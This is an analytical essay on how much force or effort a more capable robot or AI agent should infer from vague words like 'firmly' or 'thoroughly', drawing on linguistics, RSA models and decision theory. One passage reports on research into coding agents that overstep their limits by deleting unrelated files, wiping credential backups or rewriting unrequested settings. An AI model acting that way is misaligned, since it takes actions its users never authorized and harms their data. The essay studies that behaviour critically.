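# How much force or intensity a more capable agent should infer from vague instructions

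## What words like firmly, quickly and thoroughly leave open

People often tell one another how hard, how fast or how carefully to do something without naming an amount. The listener usually judges the amount well enough, because two people rarely differ greatly in strength, speed or patience. Robots and AI agents can be much stronger, faster or more persistent than the person instructing them, so the same words can lead them to do far more than that person wanted. How much force or effort a more capable agent should infer from a vague instruction depends partly on what the words mean and partly on how the agent should act when the words don't settle the amount.

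3M's leaflet for a household wall hook gives numbers for times and lengths but only adverbs for forces and speeds. The instruction for putting the hook up is "Press entire strip firmly for 30 sec.", followed by an hour's wait before hanging anything on it. To take the hook down, the customer holds it "gently" and stretches the strip "slowly" by at least six inches. People have no trouble with "firmly" here. They press much harder than they need to touch the wall, but not nearly hard enough to hurt, and the hook stays up.

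Now suppose the same leaflet goes to a robot arm that can push with anything from the weight of a coin to the weight of a grown man. "Firmly" means harder than a light touch, but it doesn't specify how much harder. Somewhere near the top of the arm's range, the hook cracks or the plasterboard gives way, and the word doesn't indicate where to stop before that. Customers never needed to be told, because a person can't push hard enough with a thumb to break the wall.

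"Firmly", "quickly", "thoroughly" and "hard" are graded words, meaning that they apply to a greater or lesser degree and have no fixed cut-off. The linguist Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, points out that such words are vague in their plain form but not, at least in simple cases like height, when they compare two things. A force gauge can settle whether somebody pressed harder than last time, but not whether they pressed hard. According to the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), "tall" means taller than some threshold that the word itself leaves open and that shifts with the cases the speaker compares against. Learning that someone is tall therefore rules out no height for certain, but it makes greater heights more probable. For the robot arm, "firmly" would likewise make light pressures unlikely and heavier ones more likely, while leaving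 a wide range of forces possible.

Writers of instructions can give a number when they need to. 3M (2024) puts "firm application pressure" for one of its industrial mounting tapes at about 100 kilopascals, or 15 pounds per square inch. In its guide to applying this family of tapes, 3M tells people working by hand to use a roller with at least 15 pounds of force, and describes a robot arm that can apply the same tape. The guide sets one target for the pressure on the tape, above 15 pounds per square inch, and no separate target for the robot.

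### Doing it too hard and doing something extra

Pressing too hard is an error of intensity, which is how much force, speed or time an agent uses, how many steps it takes, or how large a change it makes. An agent can also make an error of scope, which is the set of things the request allows it to act on. A helper who presses the hook to the wall with the right force but then rearranges the pictures on either side gets the intensity right and exceeds the scope. Overdoing means acting with more intensity, or over a wider scope, than the instructor wanted.

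The problem is sharpest for language model agents and vision-language-action models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a language model agent as an AI model that uses tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer to pursue, with much less human oversight, goals that users often state in ordinary language. *FORTH* (2026) defines a vision-language-action model as one that predicts a sequence of robot actions from an image and an instruction.

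Words like "firmly" are particularly hard for robots of this type because their training data seldom contain them. According to *TaF-VLA* (2026), standard robot datasets have many labels such as "pick up the cup" but leave out directions such as "grasp tightly". Some other systems learn how hard to grip from rewards in training, without any words for force. *FORTH* describes the resulting force as whatever the robot's controller "found sufficient".

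Most of the named errors in language model agents are errors of scope. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe programming agents that receive a harmless request and then delete unrelated files, wipe an old backup of login credentials or rewrite settings the user never mentioned. They call these actions overeager and class them as a problem of authorization rather than competence, because nobody allowed the agent to take them.

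Almost any job involves some work that the person did not mention, so it is not always easy to tell when an agent has gone beyond the request. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) therefore distinguish the requested work from unmentioned work that the job requires, and both of these from an expansion of scope. They also allow an agent more latitude when a request is vague, such as "fix the build" (get the program to compile and pass its automatic checks again), than when it is precise. That seems right, but it is hard to apply because a user who says "fix the build" has usually not thought about how much latitude they are giving.

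In software, doing too much and doing something extra often occur together. A robot arm can press harder on the same hook, but a software agent applies more effort by taking more steps, and every step has to act on something. Suppose a manager asks an agent to check a spreadsheet thoroughly. Once the agent has checked every cell, it can only be more thorough by widening the scope of the task, which means opening the files the figures came from and perhaps correcting those too. A count of out-of-scope actions therefore cannot by itself show that an agent misjudged a graded word such as "thoroughly". The agent may have misread how much checking the manager wanted, or it may have read that correctly and misjudged which files it was free to touch.

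### Whose scale

If "firmly" means some way up a scale, its meaning depends on which scale. Three scales are possible, and each is clearly the right one for some everyday request.

When a patient in a hospital bed tells a visitor, "Squeeze my hand firmly", the patient wants a squeeze that feels firm to the patient, so a visitor with a very strong grip should not use its full strength. The word applies on the instructor's scale, the range of intensities that the person giving the instruction could produce or would expect. People seem to interpret graded words partly by comparison with themselves, which gives this reading some support. The OECS entry notes that a person's own height influences whom that person calls tall, and that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old draw the line for "old" in different places.

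A coach who shouts "run as fast as you can" wants something else. The coach may be sixty and have a bad knee, and neither the coach's own speed nor any particular finishing time has much to do with the request. The words refer to the agent's scale, the range of intensities that whoever carries out the instruction can produce, and they ask for the top of it. (Even here the runner leaves a good deal unsaid in place. Nobody takes the coach to mean "and through the spectators if necessary".)

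How much force "tighten the bolt firmly" calls for depends on the joint. The right amount lies on the task's scale, which is the range of intensities that serve the purpose without causing harm, whoever does the work. In steel construction, a bolt that is firm in this sense is called "snug-tight", and engineers have spent decades trying to define the term. Carter and Schlafly (2016) explain in *What Is Snug, Anyway?* that the purpose is to bring the steel plates into firm contact, which is all that most joints need. For these joints, they write, "We don't care how much installed tension there is". Nobody has to measure the tension, and it is acceptable for some bolts to end up much tighter than others.

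The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) quotes an earlier wording of the American bolting standard that defined snug-tight only by the state of the joint, with the plates in firm contact and the nuts impossible to remove without a wrench. The Research Council on Structural Connections (RCSC), which writes the standard, later returned to an older definition. Its *Specification for Structural Joints Using High-Strength Bolts* (2014) defines snug-tight as the tightness produced by a few impacts of an impact wrench or by "the full effort of an ironworker using an ordinary spud wrench", a long-handled tool that ironworkers carry. The council made the change because of trouble with joints in which the worker first makes the bolt snug and then turns the nut by a set further amount. The final tension in such a joint presumably depends on how tight the bolt was before that turn, so "firm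 contact" alone may have left too much open.

The current definition of "snug-tight", in RCSC's *Specification for Structural Joints Using High-Strength Bolts* (2020), requires firm contact between the plates and at least the tightness produced by a few impacts, the resistance of a suitable wrench or an ironworker's full effort. The standard defines tightness partly by what the task requires and partly by what the agent can do, although it could have specified a number. This works because "full effort" has a fairly stable meaning for an ironworker with an ordinary wrench, but a machine built to shear bolts could break them at full effort.

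The upper limit also depends on the task. In ordinary steel joints, a good deal of extra tightness does no harm. But some joints have a layer of insulation between the plates, and for these RCSC advises engineers to consider how much bolt tension the soft layer can bear and to give instructions that prevent overtightening. The upper limit for the same word is then lower, even though the bolt looks the same, and a worker who did not know about the insulation could not infer this from the word.

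English has phrases that state a standard explicitly. Kennedy's examples include "as tall as we expected her to be" and "tall enough to reach the ceiling". A speaker can also ask for a bolt to be as tight as the speaker would make it, as tight as the listener can get it, or tight enough to hold. "Tighten it firmly" leaves open which of these standards the speaker means.

### Why the choice of scale matters more as ability grows

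Usually nobody notices that "firmly" leaves its scale open, because the three scales give nearly the same answer. The gap between the instructor's scale and the agent's depends on how much their abilities differ. Suppose, crudely, that "firmly" means some fraction *p* of the most a person can manage. If the instructor's maximum is *I* and the agent's is *A*, the right force is *pI* on the instructor's scale and *pA* on the agent's. The second is *A*/*I* times the first, whatever *p* is.

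Grip strength varies modestly among people. At the ages when women's grip is strongest, the *Asian Reference Values for Handgrip Strength* put the median at 25 kilograms, with one woman in twenty below about 15 and one in twenty above 36. If each woman judged "firmly" by her own grip, a woman at the strong end would squeeze about 1.4 times as hard as the median woman and about 2.4 times as hard as a woman at the weak end. That might well be unpleasant, but she would ease off within a second of seeing the other person wince. A mechanical hand with ten times the median grip would squeeze ten times as hard as the median woman on the same rule, and it would need some way of detecting the wince.

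The capability gap is the difference between what the agent can do and what the instructor could do or has in mind. As it widens, the agent's range of force grows, but the instructor's range stays the same, and so does the force that a hook, a sheet of plasterboard or a patient's hand can tolerate.

A person's body limits how much force they can use, so no one has to mention a limit. Thoroughness is more often limited by boredom and the end of the working day. Someone who asks a colleague to "check this thoroughly" can count on the colleague stopping at some point, and may never have considered what would happen if they didn't. That situation arises with an agent that can continue for thousands of steps.

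Engineers have set numerical force limits for robots that work beside people. Robotiq's *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025*, a page from a manufacturer of robot grippers, gives the current international standard's limit for clamping a person's hand or fingers as 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The figure is non-binding guidance, but the industry treats it as a benchmark. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* traces limits of this kind to medical and biomechanical work at the German accident insurers' research institute. Such a limit keeps a robot from injuring someone, but it doesn't establish how much force below the limit counts as "firmly", and a safe squeeze can still be much harder than the patient wanted.

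A strong agent should not simply act as if it were weak, because doing too little is also an error, and imitating a person can cause it. Pressing a square inch of the industrial tape at 15 pounds per square inch takes 15 pounds of force, or about 6.8 kilograms. Among the factory workers in *A Pilot Study of Five Types of Maximum Hand Strength*, the average strongest thumb press was between 8.0 and 9.7 kilograms for men, depending on age and hand, and no more than 5.9 kilograms for women in any age group. A robot that limited itself to the thumb strength of an average woman in that group would press the tape too lightly and produce a weaker bond. Similarly, a bookkeeper who only ever has time to check fifty invoices out of four thousand, and who asks an agent to check them thoroughly, probably hopes it will check all four thousand. People often hand over a job because they cannot do enough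 of it themselves, so the instructor's scale has to include what the person would expect of the agent as well as what the person could do unaided.

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) treats both doing too much and doing too little as errors in a helper. Someone mending a car expects a helper's contribution to be "neither more nor less than is required", so if the job needs four screws, they expect four and not two or six. Screws are easy to count, but Grice also asks the helper to work with "reasonable dispatch", without specifying what speed is reasonable.

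Several kinds of evidence bear on what people mean by these words and how machines act on them. Experiments in which people press, squeeze or strike on instruction can show how much force a word produces and how widely people differ. But if the participants are about equally strong, the experiments can't show whether the word is relative to the instructor's strength or the agent's. Robots trained on words for force and speed can show that a machine can produce distinct levels for distinct words, but whether users would want those levels depends on who labelled the training data and which robot they had in mind. With language models, researchers can change a single word in a request and hold everything else constant, which is the cleanest way to isolate the word's effect, though the tasks are usually small and artificial. Records from deployed agents cover real work and real losses, but they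 seldom show whether the cause was a graded word, a misjudged scope or something unrelated. The most direct evidence would come from trials that compare ways of setting the intensity, such as a stated limit or a question back to the user, and then ask the person who gave the instruction whether the result was what they meant.

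## How linguistic theory gives a graded word its scale

The standard linguistic treatment of words like "firm" is degree semantics, in which an adjective maps each thing to a degree, or point on a scale. "Tall" maps a person to a height, "expensive" maps a laptop to a price, and "firm" would map a press to a force. The adjective is true of the thing when the degree passes a threshold. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005) paraphrases "Michael Jordan is tall" as "Michael Jordan's height exceeds a standard of tallness".

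The threshold depends on a comparison class, the set of cases against which the speaker judges the word. Kennedy and McNally's example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap by NASA's standards. In a conversation about missions to outer space, it is false that the mission was expensive. If the conversation is about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes, the same sentence is true. Applied to a press *x* and a comparison class *c*, the rule is:

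"firm" is true of *x* when force(*x*) > θ(*c*)

Here θ(*c*) is the threshold for that class. The rule doesn't specify *c*, which Kennedy and McNally treat as a variable whose value comes from the context.

A computer program needs some comparison class, even when a sentence names none. *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives* (Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki, 2019) describes a program that translates English sentences into logic and draws inferences from them. When a sentence names no comparison class, the program uses the set of everything. That does little harm if the question is whether Mary is taller than Harry. But a robot with a similar default might judge "firm" against every force it could apply, and so use its own scale without anyone having considered whose scale to use.

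### Words with an endpoint and words without one

Some graded words don't need a comparison class. Kennedy and McNally contrast "tall", whose standard shifts with the context, with "empty", which requires that there be nothing inside. They explain the difference partly by whether a word's scale has a minimum, a maximum, both or neither. When a word is tied to an endpoint, as "closed" is for a drawer, an agent knows when to stop, however strong or patient it is.

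Part of Kennedy and McNally's evidence comes from which adverbs appear with which adjectives. In a collection of about 100 million words of British English, they found "well documented" 213 times and "much needed" 211 times, but never "very documented" or "very needed". In contrast, "very surprised" was common and "well surprised" never appeared. They argue that the type of scale and the type of standard explain much of this pattern.

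A rough version of the same test works for instructions. "Completely full" and "completely closed" sound normal, but "completely tall" doesn't, and neither does "press it completely firmly" or "work completely quickly". "Very firmly" and "very quickly" are fine. So "firmly" and "quickly" seem to belong with "tall", and a listener needs a comparison class to interpret them.

It is harder to tell whether the scale for "thoroughly" has an endpoint. "Completely thoroughly" sounds odd too, which suggests it has none, but a thoroughly soaked coat is soaked right through, which suggests it has one. When an agent checks a spreadsheet thoroughly, the last cell seems to be an endpoint, but tracing the figures back to their sources has no obvious last step. Perhaps "thoroughly" has an endpoint for how much of the spreadsheet the agent covers but none for how deeply it looks. If so, the word gives a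 tireless agent a natural stopping point only when something else limits the depth.

A robot's maximum force is a limit of its motor, not an endpoint in the meaning of "firmly". An arm that can push with 200 newtons (N) is pressing firmly well before it reaches 200 N, and a stronger motor wouldn't change what the word means.

Even endpoint words may be less strict than they seem. Siu, in *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, points out that under Kennedy and McNally's classification and a later principle of Kennedy's, a thing is clean only if it is as clean as possible. Yet people say that two towels are both clean and that one is cleaner than the other. A defender of the endpoint account can answer that people use "clean" loosely, for anything near the maximum. On either account, a robot that took "get the table clean" to mean maximally clean would scrub for much longer than its owner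 would.

### How a listener works out the threshold

People can interpret "firm" without anyone stating a threshold. One theory of how they do this starts from Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. A listener who expects speakers to follow the maxim can infer what they meant from what they said.

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework turns this idea into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain it with a game in which a speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects. But a speaker who meant the circle would be twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue", because "circle" fits only one object. A listener who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square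 a probability of 60 percent and the blue circle 40 percent.

Lassiter and Goodman extended the framework to adjectives by letting the listener infer the threshold as well. Scontras and colleagues present a version with three layers. Let *x* be the degree (here a force), *u* the utterance and θ the threshold.

The literal listener starts from a prior *P*(*x*), which gives the probability of each force before anyone speaks, and rules out every force that would make the word false:

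L₀(*x* | firm, θ) ∝ *P*(*x*) if *x* > θ, and 0 otherwise

The speaker knows the force and chooses what to say. An utterance is more useful if it leads the literal listener to put more probability on the true force, and less useful if it takes more effort:

S₁(*u* | *x*, θ) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(*x* | *u*, θ) − cost(*u*)])

The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the more useful utterance. The pragmatic listener reasons about this speaker and infers the force and the threshold together:

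L₁(*x*, θ | *u*) ∝ *P*(*x*) · *P*(θ) · S₁(*u* | *x*, θ)

Two pressures determine where the threshold ends up. If it were very low, nearly every press would count as firm and a speaker would have little reason to mention it. If it were very high, hardly any press would qualify, so the speaker would rarely have the chance to use the word. The listener settles somewhere in between, usually well above the average for the class. (*P*(θ) has little influence because the model normally treats all thresholds on the scale as equally likely in advance.)

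An invented example shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose "firm" simply means the top fifth of the comparison class, without any RSA reasoning. If the class consists of human presses, normally distributed with a mean of 20 N and a standard deviation of 8 N, the cut-off is about 26.7 N. If the class is instead every force a certain robot can apply, with all values from 0 to 200 N equally likely, the cut-off rises to 160 N, which is above the 140 N guideline for clamping a person's hand.

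The full model gives much the same result. Suppose that the speaker can only say "firm" or keep silent, that saying "firm" lowers the speaker's utility by 1, and that α is 4. For a press above the threshold, the probability that the speaker says "firm" then depends only on the share of the class above the threshold. It is 23 percent if that share is half and 92 percent if it is a fifth. The pragmatic listener expects an average of about 29 N for the human class and about 162 N for the robot class. The word, the speaker and the reasoning are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

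The pragmatic layer matters much less than the choice of class. Adding it moves the answer by 6 N for the human class and 29 N for the robot class, whereas changing the class moves the answer by more than 100 N. A literal listener who was unsure of the threshold and didn't reason about the speaker would expect about 23 N for the human class and 133 N for the robot class. The human figure is only 3 N above an ordinary press, which seems too weak for "firm". Goodman and Lassiter made a similar complaint about models that leave the threshold to the literal listener, based on simulations that Scontras and colleagues cite.

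The agent's scale is ambiguous in this example. The human class contains presses that people actually make, but the robot class contains every press the robot could make, counting 190 N as often as 20 N. If a robot had spent years mounting hooks beside people, its presses might look just like theirs. "Firm for this robot" would then mean about 27 N if the class contained the presses it usually makes, but still 160 N if the class contained every press it could make.

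### How a listener works out the comparison class

Speakers rarely say which comparison class they have in mind. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, extended the RSA model to infer it. A temperature of 50°F isn't warm, they note, but it may be warm for winter. Their listener knows something about the thing under discussion, which they write as *k*, and uses it to infer both the degree and the class:

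L₁(*x*, *c* | *u*, *k*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *x*, *c*) · *P*(*x* | *k*) · *P*(*c* | *k*)

Suppose somebody calls a man tall, and the listener knows he is a basketball player. Most basketball players are tall compared with people in general, so a speaker would have reason to call one "tall for a person" more often than "tall for a basketball player". The listener therefore leans towards "tall for a person". If the speaker calls him short, the listener concludes that he is short for a basketball player. The inference is reversed for jockeys, because a jockey who is called tall is probably only tall for a jockey.

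The model's important step is to separate what the listener knows about the man from the class the speaker has in mind. When Tessler and Goodman removed that separation and simply asked whether a tall basketball player or a tall person is likelier, their predictions of what a listener would infer were exactly backwards.

In a test of the model, 837 people recruited online read statements such as "he's tall" in context and rephrased them with the comparison class spelled out. The materials covered 15 pairs of adjectives, including "fast" and "slow", and 90 sets of categories. Their answers showed that people inferred the class by considering what would be remarkable enough for a speaker to mention. They also tended to prefer classes with common names and classes at an everyday level of generality, such as dogs rather than poodles or animals.

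We can try the same reasoning on the constructed robot. An onlooker watches it press something and tells a listener, "That was firm." The listener knows only that the robot's presses are spread evenly from 0 to 200 N, and considers the human class and the robot class equally likely in advance. About 87 percent of the robot's presses exceed the human cut-off for "firm" of 26.7 N, but only 20 percent exceed the robot's own cut-off of 160 N. The listener should therefore put a probability of about 81 percent on the onlooker meaning "firm for a person".

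"Gentle" works the other way round. If it means the bottom fifth of the class, the cutoff is 13.3 N for human presses and 40 N for the robot's. Only about 7 percent of the robot's presses are gentle by the human standard, so the listener should assign a probability of about 75 percent to "gentle for a robot". A press of nearly 40 N could then count as gentle, even though it is harder than about 99 percent of the human presses in the example. If instructions worked similarly to descriptions, the words people use to restrain a strong machine would be the ones most likely to be interpreted on the machine's own scale.

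### What "very" and "extremely" add

A person who thinks "firmly" is too weak can say "very firmly". Psychologists tried early on to measure how much intensifiers like "very" and "extremely" add. Mosier had people rate how favourable various adjectives were, with and without intensifiers. According to Hersh and Caramazza, the intensifier moved the adjective's rating further from neutral.

A 1955 report, *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, used Mosier's data to test a more exact hypothesis, that some words "multiply the psychological values of another class of words". Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, built on the same findings. In its simplest form the idea is:

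value("very firm") = *m* × value("firm")

Here *m* is the number for "very", and it is the same for every adjective. Words like "slightly" would have an *m* below 1.

Later linguists preferred to explain "very" through the comparison class. On this view, a very expensive laptop is one that is expensive for an expensive laptop. The listener first collects the laptops that count as expensive and then sets a new threshold within that group. *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones* (Bennett and Goodman, 2015) traces the view to several earlier authors, including Kennedy and McNally. The view explains why "very" raises the implied price of a space station by far more dollars than that of a coffee, but not why "phenomenally expensive" sounds stronger than "very expensive".

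Whichever method is right, an intensifier needs a starting value to modify. The table applies three methods to the constructed example, with an invented multiplier of 1.25 for "very". Mosier's ratings had a neutral point, but a force has only a zero, so the middle row measures force from the average of the class instead.

| How "very firm" gets its threshold | Human presses | Everything the robot can do |
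|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the threshold for "firm" | 33.4 N | 200 N |
| 1.25 times the distance of that threshold from the class average | 28.4 N | 175 N |
| Top fifth of the presses that count as firm | 34.0 N | 192 N |

The methods differ by less than 6 N for the human class and by 25 N for the robot class, but the gap between the two classes is at least 146 N in every row. A listener therefore can't tell from an intensifier which scale the speaker had in mind. An intensifier can also make a mistake about the scale worse, because "very" adds at most about 7 N on the human scale and up to 40 N on the robot's. Under the simplest method, "very firm" already takes the robot to its maximum force, so "extremely firm" can't add any more.

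Bennett and Goodman propose that some intensifiers are stronger than others because they take more effort to say. They suggest, partly for the sake of argument, that intensifiers add nothing to the literal meaning, and that each phrase, such as "very expensive" or "extremely expensive", gets its own threshold. Longer and rarer words take more effort, so a listener assumes that a speaker who uses one has something more extreme to report.

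To test this, they asked 30 people (and excluded one) to estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions containing 40 different intensifiers. Longer and rarer intensifiers led to higher estimates, by roughly 9 percent for each extra syllable. In a second experiment, people ranked phrases by strength, and the pattern held when the results for "old", "expensive", "beautiful" and "tall" were combined.

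These effects are real but small. In the price experiment, length and rarity explained only about 1.5 percent of the variation, and differences between people and between objects explained far more. Bennett and Goodman also acknowledge that the cause is uncertain. A word for extreme things may be rare because extreme things are rare and people seldom talk about them. So an agent has some reason to press harder for "extraordinarily firmly" than for "very firmly", but no reason to think the person has switched to the agent's scale.

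### Whose comparison class a command uses

All of these models deal with descriptions, and mostly with adjectives, whereas "press firmly" is a command with an adverb. The change from adjective to adverb is probably a smaller difficulty than the change from description to command. Kennedy and McNally stress that verbs and adverbs can be graded too, and Morzycki (2013), in *Modification*, surveys the semantics of adjectives, adverbs and degrees together. But Haruta and colleagues leave verbs and adverbs for future work, and adverbs don't come with a noun that might supply the comparison class.

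In "a tall basketball player", the noun suggests a comparison class, basketball players. Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues, in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*, describe simple models in which the noun next to the adjective always becomes the class. The nearest equivalent in "press firmly" is the verb, which would make presses the class. But the robot needs to know whose presses those are, and the verb doesn't indicate that.

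The model needs a different prior when it is applied to a command. When an onlooker calls a press firm, the press has already happened, and the listener infers how hard it was using *P*(*x* | *k*), which represents what the listener knows about presses like that one. When a customer tells a robot to press firmly, the robot has to infer how hard the customer wants it to press, so it has to replace its knowledge of what it tends to do with a prior over what the customer might want.

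The robot's prior over the forces a customer might want changes the answer a great deal, because the threshold gives only the lower limit. Suppose the robot correctly concludes that the customer means "firm for a person", so that anything above 26.7 N qualifies. If it thinks the customer is equally likely to want any force the robot can produce, the qualifying forces run from 26.7 to 200 N and average about 113 N. The robot will then probably still crack the hook, despite having chosen the right comparison class. If it assumes instead that people want the sorts of forces people use, the average falls to about 31 N.

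The prior over what the customer wants can also settle the comparison class. If the customer almost certainly wants something in the range of human presses, a threshold of 160 N makes no sense, because the customer would almost never have reason to use the word. The robot can then rule out its own range as the comparison class. This helps, but the robot now needs to know what people want from a press before it can interpret a word that was meant to convey what the customer wants.

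Exaggeration shows the same dependence. In a model that Scontras and colleagues describe, a listener who hears that somebody paid a million dollars for a cup of coffee concludes that the speaker is annoyed about the price, because coffee never costs that much. A user might well tell an agent to check something a million times. A human assistant would know that this was a figure of speech, if only because nobody could do it. A software agent might be able to do it, so it has to spot the exaggeration by recognizing that hardly anyone wants a million checks.

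What the speaker knows about the agent also matters. Tessler and Goodman assume that speaker and listener share expectations about which comparison classes are likely. A customer who doesn't know that the robot can push with 200 N can't be relying on a threshold of 160 N that depends on that figure. For the ordinary user of an unfamiliar machine, this is a strong argument against using the agent's scale. It is weaker for an engineer who has worked with the same robot for years and may well mean "firm for this machine". Scontras and colleagues give a similar example about the speaker, as an illustration and not a measurement. The weight a listener imagines for a "heavy backpack" depends on whether the speaker is a preschooler or an Olympian.

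When the word refers to a purpose, neither person's strength determines how much force it calls for. Tessler and Goodman mention that people can build a comparison class from what a thing is for, as in "this shirt is big for the doll", but their model covers only categories that nest inside one another, such as basketball players and people. Defining the class as all the presses that would make the hook stick doesn't fit well, because it would be odd to ask for the top fifth of those presses when every one of them works. For the industrial tape that needs 15 pounds per square inch, the adhesive sets the threshold, and no survey of human or robotic presses would reveal it.

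An RSA model could in principle include the instructor's presses, the robot's presses and the presses that suit the task as three candidate comparison classes, each with a prior probability. The equations don't determine those probabilities, however. Tessler and Goodman's findings about common names and everyday categories help in choosing them for dogs and poodles, but it isn't obvious what the findings imply about a choice between human presses and robot presses.

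Grice's maxim of quantity doesn't specify how much force to use either. It helps a listener infer why a speaker added "firmly", presumably because an ordinary press wouldn't be enough. In Grice's car repair example, the mechanic and the helper can both see how many screws the job needs, but a robot holding a wall hook still has to find out how hard to press it.

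## Theories of how much to do when the intended amount is uncertain

Even after interpreting "press firmly" as well as it can, a robot will still be unsure how hard the customer wants it to press, but it has to pick a force. The standard approach in decision theory is to treat the instruction as evidence about the intended amount, then weigh how bad it would be to do too much against how bad it would be to do too little.

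Suppose the robot has heard "firmly" and believes that the intended force is normally distributed, with a mean of 27 N and a standard deviation of 6 N. Each newton short of the intended force costs *u*, and each newton beyond it costs *o*. Now imagine the robot raising its force in small steps. If it has already passed the intended force, another step costs *o* per newton. If it hasn't, the step saves *u* per newton. The robot should stop where these balance, at the force *x* for which

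P(intended force < *x*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

The best choice is therefore a quantile of the robot's belief, the force with a certain share of the probability below it. If excess and shortfall are equally bad, the share is a half and the robot presses with 27 N. If excess is four times as bad as shortfall, the share is a fifth and the robot should choose about 22 N. If the reverse is true, the share is four fifths and it should choose about 32 N.

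Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces this rule back to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. People often ask forecasters for a single number without saying how they will measure errors. In one simulation of a volatile asset price, a pessimist who always forecast almost zero had a slightly lower average absolute error than a statistician who knew how the prices arose and forecast their mean. The statistician had better information, but the median, not the mean, minimizes that error. Someone who says "press firmly" likewise doesn't specify whether pressing too hard or too softly would be worse.

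Whether it is worse to press too hard or too lightly depends on the job. If the robot presses a wall hook too lightly and notices, it can press again, but it can't undo a crack in the plastic. That favours starting gently. With industrial tape, nobody may notice a weak bond until the panel falls off, so pressing too lightly may be the worse error. The robot could therefore be right to press harder on the tape even if its belief about what "firmly" means is the same in both cases.

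These penalties matter more when the robot knows less. If the standard deviation were 12 N instead of 6 N, the two answers would move apart to about 17 N and 37 N. If the penalties instead grow with the square of the error, the best choice is what Gneiting calls an expectile, and the original answers of 22 N and 32 N become about 24 N and 30 N.

The robot may also be unsure whose scale the customer has in mind. The table adds a 20 percent chance that the customer means "firm for this robot", in which case every force from 160 to 200 N is equally likely.

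| Cost of errors | Certain of the human scale | 20 percent chance of the robot's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Excess four times as costly | 22 N | 23 N |
| Equal costs | 27 N | 29 N |
| Shortfall three times as costly | 31 N | 36 N |
| Shortfall five times as costly | 33 N | 167 N |

The possibility that the customer means the robot's scale hardly changes the best force unless pressing too weakly is more than four times as bad as pressing too hard. Above that ratio, the best force jumps to 167 N, because the odds against the robot's scale are four to one. A robot that minimized squared error would instead press with the mean of its belief, about 58 N, which suits neither interpretation. The jump to 167 N also depends on the assumption that each missing newton does equal harm, even when more than a hundred are missing. That is hard to believe of a wall hook, which either holds or doesn't.

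### Doing more because effort is cheap

The best argument for using the agent's scale comes from how people judge effort. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people, from infancy, assume others choose whatever brings the most reward minus cost. Costs differ between people, and even young children allow for this. In one experiment, two puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. Five-year-olds knew that one puppet preferred crackers and the other liked both snacks equally. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

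People also seem to expect more from those who find helping easy. Two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another manage it only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, and the toddlers judged the less competent puppet nicer. *Not So Innocent* concludes that failing to do something easy implies a lack of motivation. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper might forgive a tired colleague who checked fifty of four thousand invoices and called it thorough, but not an agent that could have checked them all in a few minutes.

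This evidence is indirect because it concerns children's judgements of puppets that weren't following graded instructions. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also stress that they are describing people's intuitive theory of how others act, not how people really act. But a listener needs that intuitive theory to work out what an instructor expects.

A small example shows how much more an able agent should do on this argument. Let *x* be the amount of checking and *a* the agent's ability, with *a* = 1 for a person. Each further unit of checking brings a benefit of 12 − *x*, since the most useful checks come first, and costs 6/*a* in effort. The agent should stop when the two are equal:

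*x* = 12 − 6/*a*

A person should stop at 6, and an agent with six times the ability should stop at 11. If the agent also stopped at 6, it would produce about a fifth less net benefit than if it stopped at 11.

Scaling the work in proportion to ability would instead give 36. In this example, checking past 12 does more harm than good, even if it takes no effort. An agent that can check with less effort therefore has a reason to do more than a person would, but not to use a fixed fraction of whatever it can do.

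It also leaves out any harm to other people. Suppose each unit of checking beyond 7 does damage worth more than 4, perhaps because the agent locks files that other people need. At 7, another unit brings a benefit of 5 and takes effort worth 1, so the net gain of 4 is less than the damage and the agent should stop. The damage starts at the same point however able the agent is. The person doing the same job stops at 6, never locks anybody out and so has no reason to mention the problem. In this example, an agent only a fifth more able than the person would reach the limit.

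The instructor's time is also no less valuable when the agent is more capable. If reviewing the agent's output has a cost of 3 per unit for the instructor, the agent with six times the ability should stop at 8, and an agent with unlimited ability at 9. On Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' account, a person who wants to help counts the other person's rewards and costs, including costs like this one, along with their own. A helpful agent would therefore count an hour of the bookkeeper's reading as a large cost even if writing the material took the agent two seconds.

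Both arguments can be right about the same job. If an agent is told to "check thoroughly", it may as well use all its ability to read four thousand invoices, since this has little effect on anyone else except whoever pays for the computing. Correcting the ledger or sending the bookkeeper sixty pages of queries does affect other people, so how much the agent corrects or sends should depend on what they can absorb. The instruction can reasonably mean that the agent should read far more than a person could but write only about as much as a person would.

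### Working out what the author had in mind

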